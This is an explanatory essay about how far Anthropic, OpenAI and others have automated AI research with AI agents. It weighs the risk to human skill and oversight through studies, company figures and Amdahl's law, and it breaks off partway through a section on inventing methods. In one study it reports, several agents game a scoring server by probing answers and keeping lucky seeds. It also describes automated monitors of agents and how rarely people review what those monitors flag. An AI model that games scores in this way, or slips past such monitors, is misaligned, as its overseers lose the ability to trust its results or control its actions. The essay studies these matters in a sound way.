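# Automating AI research with AI, and the risk to human capacity for innovation

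## What is being automated, and what human ability is at stake?

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of building better AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now give much of this work to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. If this trend goes far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at the task than the last.

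As AI takes over research work, an engineer who stops writing code may get worse at it, and a graduate who never has to write any may not learn how. Human innovation capacity is the ability of people and their organisations to discover, build and check things, including their ability to train successors. Whether automation reduces that capacity depends partly on which work it takes over.

### How a model gets made

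A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

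Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its closest entry to AI research lists duties as broad as solving problems that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty narrower tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It also rates each task by how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks under close human direction, and a 5 means it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

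Many developers don't publish their training details, so the easiest project to follow through all six phases is a small one. Hugging Face, which builds and hosts open AI models, gives a long and unusually frank account of making SmolLM3 in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Frontier models are far larger, but making them involves much of the same kind of work.

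The team first had to decide whether to train a model at all. Good open models appear almost daily, and the playbook attributes many failed projects to training a model that nobody needed. The team saw a need for a strong multilingual model that could run on a phone. That goal determined the model's size, and phone memory limits and a schedule of about three months ruled out more complex architectures.

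Design meant working out what to test. The basic tool is the ablation, a small training run that changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. Intuition is a poor substitute because it can be wrong. For instance, scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training text. The team also tried a training mix with 25% computer code, as earlier research had recommended, but scores on English tests fell, so it cut the share to 10%.

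The team then built the training software, the datasets, and a set of evaluations reliable enough to tell a good change from noise. They could reuse some existing work. SmolLM3 started from Meta's existing Llama architecture because other people had already found its failure modes.

The run itself used 384 GPUs, the processors used to train models, for nearly a month. Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply, partly because the storage system kept evicting pieces of the 24-terabyte dataset, and partly because the data-loading software was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. Epoch AI divides this phase into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the finished model's service stable for users.

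After a relaunch, the logs looked fine for two days. Then, about 1 trillion tokens in, analysis showed that SmolLM3 was scoring below the team's previous model at the same point in training, even though the previous model had little more than half as many parameters. The team had already tested every difference between the two projects except one, which was that SmolLM3 was too big for a single GPU, so the software split it across two. The engineers trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse because both halves had been starting from the same random seed. They fixed the bug within a day of spotting the gap in scores and restarted the run from the beginning.

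The last phase, communication, produced the playbook itself, which includes the dead ends that published papers tend to leave out. According to the playbook, the main run used 276,480 GPU-hours, and ablations and debugging used another 161,280.

The eight AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described these phases as a loop with smaller loops inside it, rather than a neat sequence. An experiment produces a strange result, the researcher forms a hypothesis about the cause, and testing that hypothesis takes another experiment, as in the hunt for the seed bug.

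### Engineering, experiments and judgment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Within research, carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified is a different job from knowing which experiment to specify.

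The seed bug involved all of these. Replacing the faulty data loader earlier in the run was engineering. Training a small model with and without the split was a specified experiment, which anyone competent could have done from a one-line instruction. But someone had to distrust a run whose loss, the standard measure of prediction error, was still falling as it should, then suspect the split and decide that it was worth throwing away a trillion tokens of training. Those decisions took research judgment, often called research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, trust the right results and drop dead ends.

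People tend to get more open-ended work as their careers advance. A junior employee at Anthropic might be told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

Six of the eight researchers who spoke to Owen stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were vital to a project, but their descriptions suggested that these took little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. Automating that slow work could therefore free many hours without affecting the judgments that determine whether a project is worth doing. Hugging Face similarly points out that a perfect ablation on an irrelevant question wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on an important question.

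Researchers exercise judgment as part of the labour. Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step, and many of those decisions come up during debugging. A company that hands debugging to AI therefore also hands over some of the judgment, and possibly some of the practice through which people acquire it.

### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the gain in skill that comes from practising a task rather than reading about it. Economists use the phrase for the way a factory's productivity rises with experience. Hugging Face applies it to training language models, and says a team that trains one every quarter will improve much faster than a team that trains one a year. This is the opinion of experienced practitioners, not a measurement, but their playbook gives an example. When the new data loader made SmolLM3's loss curve noisier, the team recognised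 the pattern. They had learned it incidentally years before, while chasing a bug in which the software shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch. They checked for the same fault and found it.

One of Owen's interviewees, Participant 8, doubted that handing implementation over to AI would help research much. Their reason was that in new work, writing the code yourself forces you to see every decision in it, and you need to remember those decisions when something breaks. Only two of the eight interviewees raised this concern, and they were speaking in 2024, when coding tools were far weaker.

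*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) offers a good reply, comparing AI assistance to high-level programming languages, which let developers build more complicated software than they could by writing machine instructions. Most programmers lost their familiarity with those instructions, and the field did not suffer for it. The comparison is weaker for AI agents because a compiler, the program that translates a high-level language into machine instructions, very rarely makes a mistake. Programmers can forget the instructions because they almost never have to check them. As long as agents make errors that matter, someone or something has to catch them.

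Catching errors draws on much the same skill as doing the work. A reviewer looks for bad decisions, but may not notice that a decision was made at all without having faced a similar one. Research on industrial control rooms and cockpits identified this problem decades ago. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process and leave a human operator to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding, but skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator may become inexperienced after watching for long enough.

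The experimental evidence is suggestive and a little mixed. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), eighteen people either steered a moving display or watched an automatic system steer it. Those who steered noticed changes in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately. Learning by steering also made people better monitors, but practice at monitoring did not improve their steering. However, a review by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also cites earlier studies that seemed to favour automatic control for detecting failures. Tracking a display is also very different from reading ten thousand lines of someone else's code. The most applicable result is the one-way transfer from steering to monitoring, which gives a reason to doubt that reviewing alone will maintain a skill.

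In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that some employees were taking on a wider range of work but feared losing the deeper skills needed for both writing and critiquing code.

### Three ways to lose capacity

"Eroding innovation capacity" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An engineer who debugged training runs for ten years but has spent the last two asking an agent to do it may be slower and less sure when the agent fails. To measure this, a researcher would need to test the same people before and after they hand the work to an agent.

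Failed skill formation affects people who never had the skill in the first place. A newcomer who has always worked with an agent may produce good results from the first week and still never learn to tell a real finding from a bug. Comparing experienced researchers with their former selves would miss this. Anthropic, introducing a trial with software developers, says it is unclear whether handing one's thinking to AI prevents people from developing such skills on the job.

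Organisations can also lose knowledge that no single member holds. The SmolLM3 team could isolate its seed bug because it had kept intermediate copies of its previous model and knew which components it had already tested. Colleagues also share much of what they know informally. An employee quoted by Anthropic said work used to depend on small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A company might lose these exchanges, and with them its means of training successors, even if every employee stays skilled.

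The rate of innovation is how much new work comes out in a year, by whatever means, while human capacity for innovation is what people could do, understand and correct. Capacity can fall even as the rate rises, as in a laboratory whose agents double its output while its staff lose track of how the systems work. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

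Chan and colleagues make a similar separation in their proposals for measuring automation. They propose tracking AI progress separately from "oversight capacity", which covers the expertise to understand the research process and the resources to control it. They suggest that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the ground-level knowledge they need to spot errors. They also suggest that oversight capacity might grow, because agents leave detailed logs, AI tools can help with review, and researchers relieved of routine coding could spend the time on oversight. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could instead spend that time making models more capable.

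### When only part of the work gets faster

Rate and capacity do meet in one place, and a rule from computer engineering shows where. Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, holds that the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes on the accelerated work, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, then

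$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The denominator is the new duration, with the old one set to 1. The work that isn't accelerated still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated work shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 8 times faster, it takes 6.25 days. The other work still takes 50, so the project takes 56.25 days and is about 1.8 times faster overall. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the overall speedup is still only 1.98 times. It can't exceed 2, because even instant coding would leave 50 days of other work.

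This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the law to research as a whole, arguing that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would speed up the whole only slightly. Disagreements about how fast AI research could go are often about *p*, the share of the work that AI can accelerate. If *p* is 90%, the ceiling on the overall speed-up rises from 2 to 10, and at 99% it is 100.

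The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people tend to do more of the work that becomes easier. Anthropic staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and make long-postponed repairs that nobody would otherwise have attempted. This extra work may be valuable, but it does not shorten the original 100 days.

The law also does not rule out a slowdown in the half of the work that is not automated. If the reviewers and planners in the example know the code less well than they did when they wrote it, their 50 days of work might stretch to 60. The project would then take 66.25 days, and the overall speed-up would drop from 1.8 to 1.5, even though coding would still be 8 times faster.

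## How much of their work have AI companies handed to models?

Two companies have published detailed figures on how much of their work models do. Anthropic reported on its code in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and on its research tasks in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, reported on its research organisation in *Research acceleration* (2026). The two companies' headline numbers measure very different things.

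| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | share of merged lines of code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 8 times | lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" while people supervise |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work |
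| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | over $600 and over $7,000 | a day's model use by the median researcher, and by one at the 90th percentile |

### Lines of code

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged, or accepted, into its shared codebase. Fifteen months later it wrote more than 80%.

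Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure counts only production lines that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed. In its August risk report, the company credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

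The amount of code per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (Anthropic's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the comparison with 2024 is the one that accompanies the data.)

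Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity over quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad their code. An agent might still write forty lines where an engineer would have written ten. Some of the most important decisions in research also add no code, such as the SmolLM3 team's decision to throw away a trillion tokens of training, so they wouldn't show up in a count of merged lines.

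Claude's share of merged code can't show on its own that people are writing less code than before, and skill decay depends on how much practice people still get. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and wrote nearly all of them by hand. At eight times that rate, the engineer now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the remaining 160 are more than the engineer used to write. The true number of handwritten lines is lower than that, perhaps far lower, because the 160 include auto-generated code and work by Claude that the tracking missed. A remark from one Anthropic employee is more informative than the percentage. By May 2026, this person had gone about five months without writing any code.

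Some of the extra code goes into long-postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when other software calls the company's models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the project estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably no one would have spent four years on it, so the estimate better indicates how much work Claude did than how much human work it replaced.

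Code output is growing outside Anthropic too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded roughly 1 billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. Anthropic notes that by mid-2026 GitHub was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The output of useful software has probably not grown fourteenfold.

### Who reads the code?

Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their time directing Claude and reviewing what it writes. An engineer who used to review 100 lines of a colleague's code a day might now have 800 to review. As the volume of code rose, human review became a bottleneck, and Anthropic has given part of the reviewing to Claude as well.

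An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. Anthropic looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website where the public uses Claude, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

This was a hard test because those bugs had all got past engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems. The reviewer still missed two-thirds of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, which matters because engineers learn to ignore a tool that raises too many.

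Another limitation of the retrospective analysis is that Anthropic attributes the code behind those incidents to its engineers, whereas most of the code the reviewer reads today comes from Claude. A model that makes a mistake because it doesn't recognise it as one may miss the same mistake when reviewing. The analysis doesn't measure how often this happens. That would require running the reviewer on bugs in Claude's own code and comparing it with a human reviewer or a model from another company.

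Besides finding bugs, reviewers have to check that code is clear enough for the next engineer to understand and build on. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how well Claude's code meets this standard, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. The company expects that once Claude's code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code entirely and only review it. Engineers would then get practice only in monitoring, which did not improve steering in Kessel and Wickens's experiment.

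Anthropic has automated much of its supervision of agents too. Around 30,000 agents were active at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Park Jeonghwan (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the company's measurements. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same document, describes two automated layers. The first checks actions before agents take them. It assessed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or over 20,000. The second examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

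So for every transcript a person reads, about 2,000 flagged ones get no human review. This may be adequate if the automated systems are good at ranking what they flag, and dangerous if they aren't. Park says that to find out, outsiders would need the rate at which the monitors detect known misbehaviour, and independent red-teaming, in which outside experts try to get bad behaviour past the monitors.

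Besides work awaiting review, Anthropic has a backlog of ideas, tools and simulations. Its employees, working with Claude, now produce far more of these than the company has the capacity to pursue. Choosing among them takes research judgment, and faster coding does not speed up that choice.

### Work that Claude leads

Claude could write 80% of the code while a person decided what all of the code should do. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic published it on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as aiming to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

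To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge rated each one on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5.

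The important line is between level 3, where AI collaborates with a person, and level 4, where it leads and can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a model's test scores have fallen. If they work through the possible causes together and the researcher picks each test, Claude is collaborating. If Claude investigates on its own and the researcher reads its diagnosis afterward, Claude is leading. In both cases, the researcher decided that the falling scores were worth investigating.

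IT之家 reports that by August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, which implies that it collaborated without leading (level 3) on about two-thirds. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. The index counts tasks that have reached a threshold. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, a large group of them could move from level 3 to level 4 within a few months, and the index would jump even though Claude had not improved dramatically at any single task. The index could also stay flat while Claude improved a great deal within level 3.

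The share of work that Claude leads also depends on which tasks staff choose. The sample comes from July, when staff had already adapted their work to Claude. If a team does more of what Claude is good at, the share rises even if Claude's abilities stay the same. Anthropic also uses its own model to judge how much its own model contributes. Park says outside verification would require a common method across companies and a check on the judging model by a third party or another company's model.

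The work Claude leads at Anthropic seems to involve a larger share of safety research than the company's other AI work. By Anthropic's figures, safety research took 6% of the compute used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, and 12% of the compute used for the AI-led part. IT之家 points out that these shares are a poor measure of how hard people are working on safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

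### Agent hours, tokens and experiments

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents. It defines "researcher" as anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the agents' total was 3.1 times the researchers'.

The figure is a sum of agents' running time, so it does not mean that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts it at 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, counting agents that run side by side and the subagents they start. One agent running day and night would account for 24 of those hours.

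Hours of agent time are also a poor measure of how much research gets done. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a night on an approach that fails. If OpenAI made the same model run twice as fast, its agents could finish the same work in half the time, and the ratio of 3.1 would fall. The ratio shows that researchers now rely heavily on agents, but a ratio twice as high would not mean that agents had done twice as much work.

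Spending is a similarly flawed measure, because a researcher can run up a large bill by giving an agent a badly framed problem. In January the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculates these figures at API prices, the rates it charges outside customers, so its actual costs may be quite different. The heaviest users have organised their work around agents more than the median researcher has, and an average would hide this.

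OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of them went toward writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring training runs and in technical help. Over the same period, researchers asked their colleagues for help less often. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

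The token count in that last finding is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because planning takes few words whoever does it. "Drop the project and try the other dataset" could redirect a month of work, while the code that follows might run to thousands of lines. If agents took over all the planning, it might still make up a small share of their output. OpenAI does say that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system, and Owen's interviewees gave a similar account of planning by people.

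Experiment counts measure research more directly than token counts do. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI acknowledges that its available compute also grew significantly. Researchers with more GPUs can run more experiments with the same tools, so the figures don't show how much of the increase is due to agents.

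Another limitation is that counting experiments gives substitute work the same weight as the work researchers had planned. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the work OpenAI analysed on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Increases for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. August was therefore a record month for experiments even though researchers had to move away from some of their planned work. A count also gives a careless ablation the same weight as one that changes the design of the next model.

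OpenAI says the overall pace of research will probably rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Compute may also limit the pace. OpenAI thinks agents' success rate on real research tasks could be a more useful measure than the amount of code, though it is harder to develop and validate. In its first results, agents succeeded more often over time, but more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved human intervention.

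METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes AI's contribution to research inputs from any acceleration in research output, meaning more capable models. Nearly all the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI above concern inputs or activity. People usually want to know about output, but it only becomes visible once a company has trained the better model, and some of the improvement will come from human work and extra compute. METR also warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research tend to favour the successes.

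### Companies that publish less

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure and Anthropic's 80% could both be true of one company, because Anthropic's measures who wrote the lines, while Google DeepMind's measures whether a person steered or contributed to the change. If an engineer corrected an agent once during a 500-line change, the correction would barely affect Anthropic's figure, but the whole change would count towards Google DeepMind's.

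There appear to be no public figures for Meta, Microsoft, xAI or the leading Chinese developers that compare with Anthropic's index or OpenAI's count of agent time. But according to METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR obtained non-public information from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, including information about how they use their models internally. A lack of public figures is not evidence that a company has delegated less.

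*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some governments have begun to require transparency from frontier developers, but CSET found that the early rules do not focus on indicators of progress in automating research.

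Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their figures, and both have something to gain from them because they sell the agents whose use they are reporting. OpenAI later repeated the 3.1 figure in a piece about how better models make more work worth paying for. Anthropic also has a policy motive, because rapid automation supports its case for slowing frontier AI development. The figures may still be accurate, and both companies published caveats that weaken their headline claims. But they chose what to measure, and a company with an unimpressive figure could have withheld it.

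Anthropic says it will embed independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, partly so that they can monitor measures like these. The public may still not see the evidence. METR examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

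## What research can models do without human direction?

Models now often beat skilled researchers when a person has set the goal and a computer can score the result. They do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or whether a result is any good. A model's score on a test of research ability therefore depends heavily on how much a person decided beforehand.

### Fixed goals

Every time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance, so Claude only has to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again.

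In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The company itself warns against reading much into the absolute number. The human figure of 4 reflects at most one working day, and someone with a week would presumably exceed it. The comparison between models is more reliable, because Anthropic runs the same test each time.

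Researchers often work on this kind of task with a model rather than handing it over completely. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how much a better model helps them. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without random assignment, the better researchers might have picked the newer model. The speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

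Reproducing published research also has a known answer. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and must rerun the code to get the same results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

METR's best-known measure compares tasks of many kinds by how long they take a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours.

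These figures depend on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people, which are uncertain because some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and some had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be as low as 5 hours or as high as 28.

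### An open problem with a score

Weak-to-strong supervision is an unsolved problem in AI safety. A weak model has to train a stronger one without lowering the stronger model's performance to its own level. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked with two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, after learning from the weak model's often mistaken labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

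$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap between the two.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran their own experiments, and shared findings on a forum. In total they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

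The agents had several advantages over the researchers. They could build on the researchers' code, and they put in far more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to score well on that test.

Some of the agents cheated. One worked out the correct answer for an example by changing its prediction and checking whether the score rose or fell. Others trained the same model from many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest by chance. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game but predicted none of these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries, but the $18,000 doesn't include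 the human judgment this took.

The agents' best method also worked on new datasets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse.

Neither of these tests involved a large model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had recovered 78% of the gap, although Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective. The method that recovered 97% may therefore still work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their implementation was partly to blame for the weak result on Sonnet 4, because they tried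 only one simple way of getting the large model's opinion. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents work with.

People chose the problem, and they picked one that suits automation because it has a single objective score, which most problems in AI safety lack. They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. More detailed instructions did harm. When the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, agents rushed into full experiments when they could have tried a small test first.

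### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude chooses the next step in an investigation better than the company's researchers do. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

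Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic selected because the researcher had gone wrong, when even a mediocre suggestion would look good, so it does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

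The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do overall. Let *q* be the share of decisions at which the researcher goes astray. If 20% is about right for Mythos Preview, and every decision resembles one of the two samples, then Claude has the better idea in this share of cases:

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

If researchers go astray in one decision out of five, Claude would have the better idea about 29% of the time. For Claude to have the better idea more than half the time, researchers would have to go astray in more than 68% of their decisions. Anthropic's researchers presumably go astray less often than that.

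Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, but researchers would have to know when to follow it, which takes the same research judgment that the test was meant to measure. Researchers on a detour usually don't know they are on one, and following Claude every time would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since every model was tested on the same 129 moments. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, with a sample that small, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points by chance. The judge's verdicts are also guesses, based on how the actual session went, about what would have happened if the researcher had followed Claude's suggestion.

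### How often people step in

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

People still give agents substantial direction. They stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. An intervention might be a one-line hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

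Anthropic's comparable figure looks much better. On its most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, which is a stricter standard than OpenAI's. However, a task can be open-ended without being long, staff may avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail, and another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded.

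In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

This was an impressive piece of debugging, but the crash made the problem obvious and the fix was easy to check. The SmolLM3 team's seed bug was much less obvious, and someone had to suspect a fault before it could be fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

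### Inventing a method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The researchers started from a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two frontier models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to each invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to find an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

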